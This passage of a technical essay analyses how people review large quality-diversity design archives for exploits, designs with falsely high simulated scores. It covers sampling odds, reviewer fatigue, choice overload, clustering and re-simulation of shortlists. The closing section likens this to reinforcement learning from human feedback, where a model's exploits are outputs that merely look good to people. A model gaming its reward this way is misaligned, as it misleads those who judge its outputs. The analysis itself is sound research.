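Reading 789 entries at 30 seconds each takes 6.6 hours. The computing for one run cost between about $13 and $62, so paying someone more than about $10 an hour to read the archive would cost more than the search that produced it.

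The later entries were still useful, so stopping after 100 evaluations would have lost something. If ten points are spread evenly along a one-metre line, the average distance between any two is 41 centimetres. With a hundred points it falls to 34 centimetres, even though the extra points fill real gaps. Ishida and colleagues think something similar happened in their archives, where new entries added distinct reasons within the range already covered. Average quality also kept rising, except for book recommendations, where it stayed nearly flat.

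A reader probably learns less from the 700th entry than from the 70th, but takes just as long to read it. The researchers measured the archives' quality, diversity, coverage and size, but none of these measures shows what archive size helps a person choose well.

### What a random sample can tell

Someone who can't check every design can check some at random. If a share p of the archive consists of exploits, m random checks miss all of them with probability (1 − p)^m. This falls to 5% when

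m = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

If 5% of the designs are exploits, 59 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one. If 1% are exploits, the same chance requires 299 checks. At two minutes per simulation, 59 checks take about 2 hours and 299 take about 10 hours.

The size of the archive hardly matters here. The formula assumes a very large archive, and smaller ones need somewhat fewer checks. For example, if 6 of 577 designs are exploits, 226 checks are enough. Reviewers can therefore use sampling to find out with little work whether even a map of 62,500 designs has a widespread problem.

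Random sampling is a poor way to show that a map has no exploits. If a reviewer checks 59 randomly chosen designs and finds no exploits, they can say with 95% confidence that exploits make up less than 5% of the archive. That still allows for 28 exploits in the airfoil map and about 3,100 in the larger one. If just one of 577 designs is an exploit, the reviewer has to check 549 to have a 95% chance of finding it.

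These numbers also assume that every check is perfect. In Staffelbach and colleagues' study of faulty wind simulations, the most accurate group caught about 64% of the bad results and wrongly rejected about 15% of the good ones. At that detection rate, the 59 checks become 93 and the 299 become 467. False alarms would be a bigger nuisance, because someone who reviewed 577 designs with this accuracy, 6 of them exploits, would catch about 4 exploits and reject about 86 good designs.

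Checking a random sample also reveals little about the design that a person is most likely to pick. A reviewer who checks 59 airfoils at random has only about a one in ten chance of seeing the highest-scoring one.

### Why size matters even if only one design gets checked

Suppose each elite has a 0.5% chance of being an exploit that outscores every honest design. The figure is invented, but it shows the effect of archive size. The chance that the top scorer among n elites is an exploit is then

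1 − (1 − 0.005)^n

This is 12% for 25 elites and 94% for 577. It passes 50% at 139.

A careful designer would check the top scorer, reject it if it fails and move on to the next. Checking one design takes the same time in any archive, but a larger archive has more exploits at the top of the list. In the archive of 577, an average of 2.9 exploits rank above the best honest design, so the designer needs about four checks to reach it. If the check catches only 90% of exploits, each additional exploit is another chance to accept a bad design.

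| Elites | Top scorer is an exploit | Average checks to reach an honest design | Designer accepts an exploit if the check catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12% | 1.1 | 1% |
| 577 | 94% | 3.9 | 25% |
| 62,500 | almost certain | 314 | almost certain |

The table assumes that exploits occur independently. This is often untrue, because exploits spread to neighboring cells and one fault in a simulator can affect a whole region of the map. Suppose the elites come in groups of ten neighbors in which either all or none are exploits. The chance that the top scorer among 577 is an exploit then falls from 94% to 25%. If a single fault affects either every elite or none, the chance is 0.5% for an archive of any size.

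The row for 62,500 elites is the least realistic because the finer velomobile map uses the same 1,000 simulations as the coarse one, so its neighboring cells share most of their errors. The calculation also uses the same 0.5% for every archive. If a larger archive contains better honest designs, an exploit needs a larger error to beat them all. A plausibility bound would also help by removing the most extreme exploits before anyone ranks the designs.

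Many exploits never have the top score in the archive. In the toy grid, a designer who wants the lowest drag picks shell A and can ignore F, but one who needs a large, highly curved shell gets F no matter how many other cells the map has.

For that designer, the number of candidates that competed for the cell matters more than the number of cells. A run of 100,000 evaluations across 577 cells averages 173 candidates per cell. If each candidate had an independent 0.5% chance of being an exploit that outscores every legitimate candidate in its cell, the winner would be an exploit 58% of the time. The true figure would probably be lower, because candidates in the same cell are often altered copies of one another. A longer search can therefore make each cell's winner more likely to be an exploit, even if the grid stays the same.

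Ordinary errors have a milder form of the same effect. Suppose all designs are equally good and their scores contain random errors that follow a bell curve. The top scorer among 25 designs is then overrated by 2.0 standard deviations on average. This rises to 3.1 for 577 designs and 4.3 for 62,500, so the error grows much more slowly than the archive. Real differences in quality reduce this error further, because the top scorer may actually be the best design.

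Designers can reduce the risk by deciding which part of the map suits them before they look at the scores. Committing to a block of 25 airfoils, instead of sorting all 577 by score, lowers the risk from 94% to 12%.

### Fatigue and choice overload

People get tired as they review designs, and the arithmetic so far doesn't account for this. Fatigue has long been a problem in interactive evolution, in which a person's judgments replace the fitness function. The program shows a set of pictures or plays some sounds, the person rates them or picks favorites, and the program breeds the next set from the best. Takagi (2001), in *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, surveyed about 250 papers and concluded that fatigue usually limits such a search to 10 or 20 generations. The number of designs per generation depends on how many fit on a screen or, for sounds and movies, how many a person can remember.

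One art program in the survey shows 20 images at a time, so 10 or 20 generations come to 200 to 400 images, fewer than the 577 airfoils. The comparison is rough because Takagi's limit summarizes experience in the field and is not a measured rate of decline. The users also mostly judged by taste, which is probably quicker than looking for errors. In *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity*, Sfikas, Liapis and Yannakakis (2023) showed only four elites at a time to limit fatigue, but they tested their system with simulated users, who don't get tired.

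Mistakes caused by fatigue may also matter more in a final choice than during an evolutionary search. Takagi reports simulations in which realistic fluctuations in people's ratings had little effect on such a search. The search uses many ratings, so one careless rating can do only limited harm, whereas one careless judgment in a final choice can decide which airfoil the company builds.

A large archive might also make it harder to choose at all, an effect psychologists call *choice overload*. In the best-known experiment, shoppers at a grocery store saw a tasting table with either 6 or 24 jams. Of those who saw 6 jams, 30% later bought one, compared with 3% of those who saw 24.

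Later studies often failed to find the effect. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. The average effect of a larger set was practically zero, at 0.02 standard deviations in the direction of overload (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.12). But the results varied much more than chance would explain. People with expertise or clear preferences tended to benefit from more options, and their results differed from other people's by about half a standard deviation.

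In *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015) analysed 99 observations of 7,202 people and reached a different conclusion, finding a significant overall effect after taking four factors into account. Overload is more likely when the options are complex, the task is difficult, people are unsure what they want, or they mainly want to save effort. The first three describe many designers with a new archive fairly well. But designers also tend to have expertise, which Scheibehenne and colleagues found protects against overload.

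Zhang and Xu (2021) argue in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens* that the findings disagree because satisfaction rises with the number of options and then falls, peaking at different points for different people and tasks. Most experiments compare only two set sizes, such as 6 and 24. If satisfaction peaks at 8 options, the larger set will probably look worse, and if it peaks at 30, the larger set will look better. Averaging the two results could give zero even though both effects are real.

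If they are right, several hundred designs may well be past the peak for most people. But few experiments have used nearly that many options. The larger sets in the analysis by Scheibehenne and colleagues averaged 34. The largest had 300 wallpapers, and people were 0.54 standard deviations less satisfied with their choice from it than with a choice from a set of 60. That result comes from a single experiment in which 65 people made a hypothetical choice.

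Nearly all of this research measures whether people choose something, how much they consume or how satisfied they are. For design review, it is more useful to know whether people choose worse when they have more options, because a designer can be satisfied with an exploit.

In *Reducing cognitive demand fails to mitigate choice overload*, Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 17 people choose posters from sets of 6, 12, 16 or 24. Each person had rated the posters beforehand, so the researchers could compare each choice with that person's highest-rated poster in the set. As the sets grew, people looked at a smaller share of the posters. Their choices also fell further short of the best one when all the posters were attractive, but hardly changed in quality when all were unattractive. This difference was large by the usual conventions (a partial eta squared of 0.43).

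An archive of elites resembles the attractive sets, because every design in it has already beaten the others in its cell. People looked at only 69% of the posters in those sets on average, and took less than six seconds to choose. If engineers behave similarly, they will skip many designs in an archive of hundreds. The time estimates for looking at every design would then be too high, but only because engineers would leave some designs unseen.

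The decline in choice quality is harder to interpret. Ratings varied more within the attractive sets, with a spread of 1.07 points compared with 0.41, so people could lose more by missing the best poster. Ratings also contain some error, and the highest of 24 is more likely to be a fluke than the highest of 6. Part of the decline may therefore come from how the researchers measured it. An engineer who has to build the chosen design also has more reason to keep looking than someone picking a poster, who loses nothing by choosing badly.

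### Missing what is rare

Research on visual search is closer to the task of finding exploits. In these experiments, people look at many images and say whether each contains a target, such as a tumor in a scan or a forbidden item in a suitcase. When targets are rare, people miss a larger share of them. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, cite experiments in which the share missed rose from 10% to 30–40% or more just because targets appeared less often.

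Their own analysis covers 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It separates people's ability to tell targets from other images from their *criterion*, the amount of evidence they require before they report a target. With rare targets, the criterion became much stricter, by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). The ability to tell targets from other images did not change reliably (a difference of 0.13 standard deviations, with a confidence interval that includes zero).

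Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of exploits and wrongly rejects 10% of honest designs. If the reviewer becomes stricter about what counts as an exploit until they miss 35%, wrong rejections fall to about 1.5% under the standard model of such decisions. In an archive with 6 exploits and 571 honest designs, the reviewer then misses about two exploits instead of fewer than one, but wrongly rejects about 8 honest designs instead of 57. Total mistakes drop from about 58 to about 10.

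The shift is therefore sensible if all mistakes are equally harmful, but in design review they usually aren't. A designer who rejects a sound airfoil can often find a similar one in the next cell, while a company that builds an exploit may lose months of work.

The miss rate depends on how rare exploits are, so it doesn't rise in a larger archive with the same share of exploits. But the number of missed exploits grows in proportion to the archive's size. At a miss rate of 35%, a reviewer overlooks about 2 of the 6 exploits in an archive of 577 designs, and about 219 of the 625 in an archive of 62,500 designs with a 1% exploit rate.

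Experience seems to offer little protection against the low-prevalence effect. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between novices and professionals, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners show it too. The true average could be smaller than 1.80, however, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which may indicate publication bias, and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked the data needed for the analysis.

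The shift was about one standard deviation larger when people got feedback after every image on whether they had been right. Designers who only browse an archive get no such feedback, so the effect may be weaker for them. Those who simulate every design they like will mostly find no exploits, and may gradually stop expecting them.

A larger obstacle to applying these results is that people in search experiments know their job is to find the targets, as in the wind-simulation study, and also know what a target looks like. Exploits have no common appearance. Reviewers who relied on looking would miss nearly every error like F's, however common such errors were. The search experiments are more relevant to visible faults, such as a bump on an airfoil or a shell with no room for knees.

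Researchers also disagree about why people miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* and attribute most misses to drifting attention. If that is the main cause, shorter review sessions should help. If people miss targets mainly because they become stricter about what they report, shorter sessions alone probably won't help much.

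Attempts to reduce the effect have had little success. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including working in pairs and forcing people to respond more slowly. The only one that improved detection was inserting short periods in which targets were common and people received feedback, but this also led to more false alarms.

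A company could try the same with an archive by regularly giving reviewers a batch with many known exploits and telling them which they missed. The reviewers would probably reject more legitimate designs afterwards. In a map of 577 airfoils, losing a few of these matters little, since the neighboring cells usually contain something similar.

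## Can the archive be shortened for review without hiding exploits?

A person may well look carefully at ten airfoils even if they won't do so for 577. Several methods cut an archive down to a short list or show a few designs at a time, and whether the reviewer sees the exploits depends mostly on how the method picks designs. Picking typical designs will usually leave out a single exploit, while picking high scorers tends to include exploits, because a false score survives in an archive only if it is high. Seeing those exploits is useful if the reviewer plans to check the scores, but dangerous if they believe them.

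### One prototype for each group of designs

Prototype discovery using quality diversity (PRODUQD) shows the engineer one design from each group of similar ones. Hagg and colleagues built it on SAIL, the search that replaces most simulations with a surrogate model.

1. SAIL produces a prediction map.
2. A projection method named t-SNE places every design as a point on a flat picture. Each design is a list of numbers, ten for an airfoil, and t-SNE tries to put designs with similar numbers close together. The projection is needed because distances in a space with many dimensions become nearly equal, which makes groups hard to find.
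3. A clustering program, DBSCAN, looks for dense patches in the picture. It counts a design as the core of a cluster if enough others lie close by, and the threshold here is four. Nobody has to set the number of clusters in advance. A design that lies outside every dense patch counts as noise and belongs to no cluster.
4. In each cluster the program finds the member closest to all the others, the *medoid*. This is the *prototype* that the engineer sees. An average of the members' numbers might describe a poor or even impossible shape, so the program uses a real member.
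5. The engineer picks one or more prototypes, and all the designs in those clusters become starting points for the next search.

Hagg and colleagues ran SAIL 30 times on the airfoil problem and clustered the designs in each map. They found 10 clusters on average after projecting the designs with t-SNE, compared with 4 when they clustered the original design parameters. They also measured how often two designs in the same cluster lay further apart than two designs from different clusters, with 0 as the best score. Clustering scored 0.05 with t-SNE, 0.36 on the original parameters, and between 0.22 and 0.45 with four other projection methods. On a harder problem, designing a car's side mirror with 51 parameters and a 256-cell map, each round produced about 19 prototypes.

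Looking at ten prototypes for 30 seconds each takes five minutes, while looking through the full airfoil map at that rate takes nearly five hours. But in the doctoral thesis *Discovering the preference hypervolume*, Hagg (2021) marks several airfoil clusters as problematic because their shapes vary so widely. An engineer who accepts one of these clusters after seeing only its prototype also accepts shapes they have never seen.

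Suppose that 6 of the 577 airfoils are exploits, scattered at random, and that the map splits into ten equal clusters. There is about a 10% chance that at least one of the ten prototypes is an exploit, and about a 47% chance that a given cluster contains one. So the engineer will probably see ten designs that are not exploits, pick one, and have an almost even chance of sending at least one exploit from its cluster into the next search.

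Hiding exploits in this way partly protects the final choice. The medoid depends on a design's numbers, not its fitness, so the prototype the engineer picks in this example has only a 1% chance of being an exploit. Shell F from the toy grid, for instance, would be hidden in an ordinary cluster. The protection ends if the engineer then looks inside the chosen cluster and picks the design with the highest score.

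Hagg and colleagues mention that one could show the fittest member of each of the ten clusters in place of the medoid. A design with a false score would then appear in the gallery whenever it outscored the 57 or so others in its cluster. That seems a bad idea if the engineer picks straight from the gallery, but it is a good one if somebody simulates all ten designs first.

DBSCAN may treat an exploit with a really strange shape as noise. The exploit then gets no prototype and is left out of the gallery, even though a person has the best chance of noticing this kind of exploit. It could also end up in a cluster, because t-SNE adjusts its scale to how crowded each region is and can draw an isolated design closer to the rest than it really is.

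A family of exploits is more likely to be seen, because about five similar designs are enough to form a cluster with its own prototype. If the fault is visible, the engineer can reject the whole family with one decision instead of having to recognize each member. If the fault is invisible, the prototype makes matters worse, because six exploits make up 1% of a map of 577, but their prototype is one of eleven in the gallery, or 9%. When every design has the same fault, as with the bumps on Drela's airfoils, every prototype has it too.

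The program can also split up a family, because it compares the numbers that describe the shapes instead of the shapes themselves. An equilateral triangle looks the same after being turned by 120 degrees, but Hagg shows that such copies can land in different parts of the picture. Several prototypes could therefore come from what an engineer would recognize as one family. Hagg's later version puts identical shapes together by comparing images of them, but this would not fix an error like F's.

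### Four floor plans at a time

User-controlled MAP-Elites, by Sfikas and colleagues, never shows the whole archive. Their test problem was a floor plan for a Mediterranean apartment with ten rooms and outdoor spaces. The archive has 64 × 64 cells, and its two features are how compact the rooms are and how close the corners are to right angles. Fitness measures how well each room matches its requested area.

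1. The program generates 100 random plans and searches until about 1% of the cells hold a plan that meets the basic requirements.
2. It places a window of 9 × 9 cells over the map and shows the user four plans from inside it.
3. The user picks one, and the window moves so that the chosen plan is at its center.
4. The program picks 10,000 parents from inside the window, alters copies of them, and stores any copy that wins a cell. Then it shows four new plans.

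With ten picks, the user looks at 40 plans at most. Sfikas and colleagues consider ten a realistic number before fatigue sets in. In an example run they continued to 50 picks, the chosen plan differed little from the one after 10.

They tried six ways of choosing the four plans. Taking plans near the corners of the window gave the most varied sets, and taking the medoids of four clusters gave the fittest. They then compared these two methods with an ordinary search that ignored the user, using 12 artificial users. After ten picks with the corner method, the average plan in the archive suited the user better than the ordinary search's did in all 12 cases, and the most suitable plan was better in 9. With the medoid method, the average plan was better in 10 cases and the most suitable plan in 4. The ordinary search filled more of the map every time.

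A full window holds 81 elites. If the program shows four at random, a single exploit among the 81 has about a 5% chance of appearing on screen. It can still become a parent if it doesn't appear. Half of the 10,000 parents come from a second archive of plans that fail the requirements, leaving about 5,000 to come from the 81 elites. The program would therefore copy and alter the exploit about 60 times before the user's next pick. The corner method also skips the plans right next to the one just chosen, where close relatives of a chosen exploit are likely to be.

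When a large family of plans shares a fault, all four plans in the window can come from that family, leaving the plans without the fault off the screen. Backing out of such a region takes time. One artificial user reversed its preference after five picks and needed about five more just to come close to the search that had ignored it throughout. A designer who realizes late that a whole region is bad would be in the same position.

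Floor plans are easy to inspect. The program computes areas and angles exactly, so the likely exploits come from missing requirements. For instance, it requires interior passages to be at least half a metre wide, so it accepts a corridor of that width even though a wheelchair can't get through. An architect might well notice this, and with four plans on the screen, they have time to look.

### Favoring designs without a weak point

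Real projects usually have several objectives, and an archive that keeps a Pareto front in every cell quickly becomes too large to browse. Gaier, Stoddart and colleagues (2022), in *T-DominO*, keep one design per cell and choose it for its balance. Their score, the tournament dominance objective, compares a candidate with a set of other designs, the *anchor points*. These are the elites in the same cell and in nearby cells, some former elites, and the candidate itself. For each objective, the program counts how many anchor points the candidate equals or beats, and then it multiplies the counts:

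T(x) = ∏ₙ (number of anchor points that x equals or beats on objective n)

With ten anchor points and two objectives, a specialist that beats all ten points on one objective but only two on the other scores 10 × 2 = 20. A design that beats six on both scores 6 × 6 = 36, so it occupies the cell instead of the specialist.

In a test with five objectives, Gaier and colleagues divided the range of results on each into quarters. With T-DominO, 99% of the designs stayed out of the bottom quarter on all five objectives, compared with 25% for NSGA-II, a standard method that spreads its designs along the Pareto front. The test favors T-DominO because NSGA-II deliberately includes the extremes, but a designer who cares about all five objectives would reject most of those extremes.

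The score offers some protection against exploits because it uses ranks, so a wildly false figure scores no higher than one that barely comes first. Suppose a mediocre layout truly beats four of the ten anchor points on each objective, but a fault makes it look best on one. With two objectives, it scores 10 × 4 = 40 and beats the balanced design's 36. With four, it scores 10 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 640, while the balanced design scores 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 1,296 and keeps the cell. A single false score therefore helps less when there are more objectives. But an exploit that matches the balanced design on the other three objectives would score 2,160 and win, and a fault that inflates all four scores would win easily. Belonging to a family of exploits gives a layout no advantage, since each member has to win its own cell.

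None of this helps with a requirement that nobody scored. Gaier and colleagues tested T-DominO on a residential complex with four objectives: ventilation, space for trees, noise and the number of apartments. They list daylight among architects' usual concerns, but it is not one of the four objectives. Part of the noise figure also comes from a surrogate model trained on apartment complexes that customers had designed by hand, so its predictions may be less reliable for layouts that an algorithm produces.

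The residential map had three features, which are hard to show together on a screen, so the researchers flattened it into two-dimensional views. In each view, designs that differed only in the third feature competed again for one cell. This makes the archive much shorter but concentrates exploits. If 0.5% of the elites are exploits that beat everything nearby, and twenty elites compete for each flattened cell, about 9.5% of the survivors are exploits. (The 0.5% and the twenty are invented, and the calculation assumes that exploits occur independently.) Exploits are concentrated in the same way whenever a program shortens an archive by keeping the best scorer of each batch.

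### Removing designs that are worse on every count

A dominance filter removes every design that some other design matches or beats on all criteria and clearly beats on at least one. The remaining designs form a Pareto front. Josephson, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (1998), in *An Architecture for Exploring Large Design Spaces*, applied such a filter to hybrid electric vehicles. Their program combined engines, motors, batteries, gearboxes and control settings into vehicles and simulated each one. The filter compared the vehicles on acceleration, top speed, city fuel efficiency and highway fuel efficiency.

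| Vehicle designs | Designs left after filtering | Share left |
|---|---|---|
| 1,798 | 71 | 3.9% |
| 17,711 | 173 | 1.0% |
| 179,874 | 556 | 0.3% |
| 1,796,025 | 1,078 | 0.06% |

The filter removes a larger share as the set grows, but reviewing 1,078 designs at 30 seconds each still takes about nine hours. Adding criteria usually makes the list longer. Filtering the 17,711 designs on two of the criteria left between 2 and 36, while filtering on all four left 173.

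Josephson and colleagues describe the filter as lossless because every removed design is worse than one that remains, but that holds only for the computed scores. Suppose a car is accurately scored as reaching 60 miles per hour in 9 seconds and traveling 40 miles per gallon. A second car has the same acceleration and a computed efficiency of 42 miles per gallon, but its true efficiency is 36. The filter removes the first car and keeps the second, even though the first is better. A single exploit can remove many accurately scored designs this way. If the engineer later finds the exploit and removes it, those designs don't return until someone reruns the filter on the full set, which took about four and a half hours for the largest run.

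A tolerance makes this less likely. The user sets a margin ε for each criterion, and the program treats smaller differences as ties. With a margin of 3 miles per gallon, the two cars tie and both stay on the list. The longer list takes the engineer more time to review, and somebody has to estimate how wrong the model might be.

Josephson and colleagues also report people noticing false results in a large set of designs, which is rare in this field. Their program plots the remaining designs as points, with one criterion on each axis. While they were developing the vehicle models, these plots quickly revealed vehicles with impossibly high top speeds. On another occasion, the points fell into layers because the simulation's time steps were too coarse. The observers were the researchers themselves, who knew the models well, and nobody counted the errors they missed. Still, a plot of a thousand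 points showed patterns that a gallery of ten prototypes couldn't have shown.

The Toyota Prius and many later hybrids have better official efficiency figures for city driving than for highway driving, because braking recharges the battery. The team also saw designs that were more efficient in the city, and considered this quite unreasonable. The 1998 model may well have been wrong in some other way, but this pattern alone didn't prove it. A reviewer who relied on the same intuition could have thrown out good designs.

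Josephson and colleagues suggest looking for outliers, since these tend to be interesting designs or signs of a broken model or a software bug. PRODUQD's clustering step leaves such designs out of the gallery if it classes them as noise, but the noise points could easily be listed beside the prototypes. Josephson and colleagues also say that an absence of outliers should give some confidence in the models. This seems too generous, because if a simulator underestimates drag for every design in a family, the points move together and none of them stands out.

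### When a choice steers the next search

With PRODUQD and user-controlled MAP-Elites, picking a design also decides where the program searches next, so a mistake can multiply. Suppose an airfoil archive of 577 designs contains one exploit, and the engineer picks the cluster it belongs to without ever seeing it. The exploit is then one of about 58 starting points for the next search.

Whether later rounds correct the mistake depends on where the false score comes from. In the airfoil test, each round of PRODUQD added 100 simulations, which could correct an error in the surrogate model but not one in the simulator. Even surrogate errors may remain. Hagg and colleagues found nearly the same prediction errors with PRODUQD as with plain SAIL when each used 500 simulations in total, although PRODUQD spent its simulations on a smaller region.

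Starting from the chosen cluster also doesn't keep the search there. In the mirror experiment the results drifted, and one mirror in the final set looked more like a rejected prototype than like the selected one. To limit this, Hagg, Asteroth and Bäck (2019), in *Modeling User Selection in Quality Diversity*, built a model of the user's choice. It keeps the flat picture from the moment of the choice and uses Gaussian processes to place new designs in it. For each new design x it then computes the drift:

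d(x) = δS / (δS + δS̄)

Here δS is the distance from x to the nearest selected design, and δS̄ is the distance to the nearest rejected one. The drift is 0 for a selected design and 1 for a rejected one. The search then uses a reduced fitness:

f′(x) = f(x) × (1 − w × d(x))

The user sets the weight w. The following example uses invented numbers, with w set to 1 and all three designs competing for the same cell. The user has picked a group that contains an unnoticed exploit.

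| Candidate | Computed fitness f | δS | δS̄ | Drift d | Reduced fitness f′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered copy of the exploit | 6.0 | 0.2 | 3.8 | 0.05 | 5.7 |
| Honest design between the groups | 7.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 3.5 |
| Honest design near a rejected group | 8.0 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.8 |

Without the penalty, the last design would win with 8.0. With it, the copy of the exploit wins, although its false score was the lowest of the three before the penalty. The formula works as intended, because the user picked that group. But the program cuts the fitness of legitimate designs outside the group, so a false score no longer has to exceed their original fitness to win.

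The best weights in the experiments were much higher, 10 for one task and 200 for the other. With w = 10, the factor 1 − w × d is negative when d exceeds 0.1. Taken literally, the formula would then give the worse of two designs with the same drift the higher score. Hagg and colleagues describe the penalty as a value between 0 and 1, so their program may cap it.

The model was tested on two tasks in a maze whose inner ring has three exits. In one task, each design was a path drawn through seven points; in the other, it was a small neural network that steered a robot. The score rewarded short paths, regardless of which exit they used. After a first search, a fixed rule selected all paths that left the ring by one particular exit, and the program searched again. Each task had 18 runs, and the figures are medians.

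| Method | Drawn paths: right exit | Drawn paths: wrong exit | Robots: right exit | Robots: wrong exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the choice | 33% | 66% | 33% | 66% |
| Start from the chosen designs | 65% | 18% | 44% | 52% |
| Apply the drift penalty | 58% | 39% | 60% | 39% |
| Do both | 72% | 7% | 60% | 36% |

These results show how closely the search follows a user's choice, whether or not the choice was good. It follows closely for drawn paths, so a chosen exploit would probably have many descendants. Robots are harder to steer because a small change in a neural network can send the robot through another exit. Even if the user chooses a robot that isn't an exploit, its descendants could behave quite differently, so checking the first robot isn't enough to show that they are sound.

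Hagg and colleagues acknowledge that users will occasionally misclassify a design, and they expect several rounds of selection might be needed. They also say that it should be possible to withdraw a decision by removing its penalty from the formula, but that the effect on the search is unknown. Removing the penalty wouldn't remove the exploit's copies from the archive, so after discovering an exploit, it seems safer to restore a copy of the archive saved before the bad choice, if one exists.

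### Who made the choices in these tests

None of these experiments tested a person's judgment. The choices in the airfoil runs and the maze followed fixed rules, and the mirror runs began with the two prototypes that were furthest apart. Hagg later simulated a group of "creators" who picked shapes for throwing stars and wing profiles.

The 12 artificial users of Sfikas and colleagues were formulas based on compactness, right angles or both, which are the two axes of the map. The researchers chose these criteria because their method works best when the user's taste matches the axes, but a real architect might care about the view from the kitchen. The formulas also leave out the doubts a designer can have about a plan or its score. The researchers name a trial with experienced designers as the next step, and they expect people to find it harder to choose among complex floor plans.

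Later work has not filled the gap. The 2024 survey *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI* still lists the use of people's feedback during the search as a future direction. It also mentions a way to extract readable rules from MAP-Elites archives, which would shorten the review even further. A single exploit would hardly affect such a rule, but a large family of exploits could produce a false rule, and someone reading it wouldn't see the designs behind it.

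There seems to be no published experiment in which people reviewed a shortened archive with known exploits in it, so we don't know whether they catch more exploits among ten prototypes than among 577 elites. The car game that Walton and colleagues studied in 2024 is still the largest test with people, and its galleries of 12 cars contained no known exploits. Research from 2025 and 2026 on AI advice and choice overload is only indirectly relevant. For example, the poster experiment by Seo and colleagues suggests that some engineers would skip a few designs even in a gallery of 19 mirror prototypes.

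### Re-simulating a shortlist before choosing

The alternative is to check a small number of designs by a better method *before* anyone commits to one.

1. The program draws up a shortlist.
2. Engineers run each design on it through the real simulator, or through a more detailed one if the search already used the real simulator.
3. They replace the old scores with the new ones and mark every design whose score changed a lot.
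4. The designer chooses from the corrected list.
5. If a design fails, engineers also check its neighbors in the map, because exploits tend to come in families.

If the list consists of the top scorers, its length matters. Suppose again that each of 577 elites has an independent 0.5% chance of being an exploit that outscores every honest design. A list of the top five then has about a 17% chance of containing only exploits, in which case the check finds them all and leaves the designer with nothing to choose. For a list of the top ten, that chance is below 0.1%. If the exploits come from one family, they can displace the honest designs from a longer list too.

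Clustering can shorten the archive to a list of each cluster's prototype and top scorer. That list would contain up to 20 airfoils or 38 mirrors, and the noise points could be added. Including the prototypes prevents one family from taking up the whole list, and including the top scorers means reviewers check any lone exploit that leads its cluster. Nobody seems to have tried this combination, but each part of it is simple.

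For the mirrors, 38 extra simulations would add about 6% to the 600 that each search run had already used. Hagg went further and simulated every mirror in the final maps, which for a full map means 256 simulations, or 43% of the search budget. The simulated maps showed the same general trends as the predicted ones. Each city block layout takes about a week to simulate, so a list of two or three is more realistic there.

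A search can also include a step that shortens the archive. *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (2024), on generating test environments for artificial agents, describes a program that fills an archive using a surrogate model, samples a smaller set of environments from it, and runs those in the real simulation.

Drug discovery has more experience with shortlists of this kind. *Docking* programs estimate how well a molecule fits into a protein, and researchers now use them on billions of molecules at a time. The blog Practical Fragments (2024) reports that Brian Shoichet's group at the University of California, San Francisco encountered molecules that "cheat" the scoring function and turn out to be completely inactive in the laboratory. These molecules are rare, but they can make up a growing share of the top hits as screens get larger.

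To fix this, the group rescored the top molecules with methods that work on different principles. According to *Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (2024), this lowered the rank of high-scoring molecules that don't bind for nine proteins, and affected the true binders comparatively little. The tests used past results, so the researchers already knew which molecules worked. That is better evidence than most design studies offer, since engineers rarely build the designs they reject.

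Other chemists combine several of these methods. *Application of In Silico Filtering and Isothermal Titration Calorimetry* describes a search for molecules that block a protein named MDM2. The researchers ranked molecules by the sum of several scoring functions, so a molecule couldn't reach the top by exploiting a flaw in just one of them. They kept 20,000, grouped these into about 1,000 clusters, and reviewed the top 500 clusters by hand. This shortened list was still long, and about 130 molecules then went to the laboratory for physical testing.

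Better methods of rescoring a shortlist cost more. Sindt, Bret and Rognan (2025) applied eight rescoring methods, from simple formulas to quantum mechanics, to ten large hit lists with known laboratory results. The most sophisticated methods usually gave the best predictions. An engineer who saves money by rerunning the shortlist in a slightly finer version of the same simulator may catch far fewer exploits than one who pays for a different kind of calculation.

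Re-simulation has another weakness if the designer simply picks the new top scorer. Among ten equally good finalists, random errors in the second simulator would inflate the winner's score by about 1.5 standard deviations on average. Designers therefore have reason to keep the list short and treat small differences between finalists as ties.

Some exploits will be missed whatever the budget. Running the same simulator again wouldn't expose shell F, and a different program could expose it only if F is on the list. Neither program will detect a missing requirement, such as room for the rider's knees, if both compute only drag, so somebody still has to check the finalists for what the score left out.

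## How does a final human choice compare with preference feedback in language-model training?

A designer choosing among archive elites judges finished designs, for example by checking whether each has room for the rider's knees. The archive has already selected those designs by a computed score such as drag. Language-model developers often collect people's judgments earlier, while the model is still in training, and turn them into a score that an automatic process uses for selection. Designs that exploit an archive's score therefore have good computed scores, whatever they look like, while a trained model's exploits tend to be outputs that look good to people.

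### From comparisons to a trained model

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and players of Atari games this way. Developers of language models later adopted the same basic procedure:

1. The model produces outputs. People look at them in pairs and pick the better one.
2. Developers fit a *reward model*, a second network that gives each output a number r. They adjust it until the numbers predict people's choices as well as possible under the formula P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).
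3. Training changes the language model so that its outputs earn a higher predicted reward, while a penalty keeps it near its starting point.

If two outputs have the same reward, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being the favorite. A 1-point lead raises an output's chance to 73%, and a 2-point lead raises it to 88%. Adding 100 to every reward would not change these chances, because they depend only on the differences between rewards. A reward therefore has no natural unit or limit. An impossibly low drag figure can reveal a problem with a velomobile shell, but no law of physics rules out a reward of 9.

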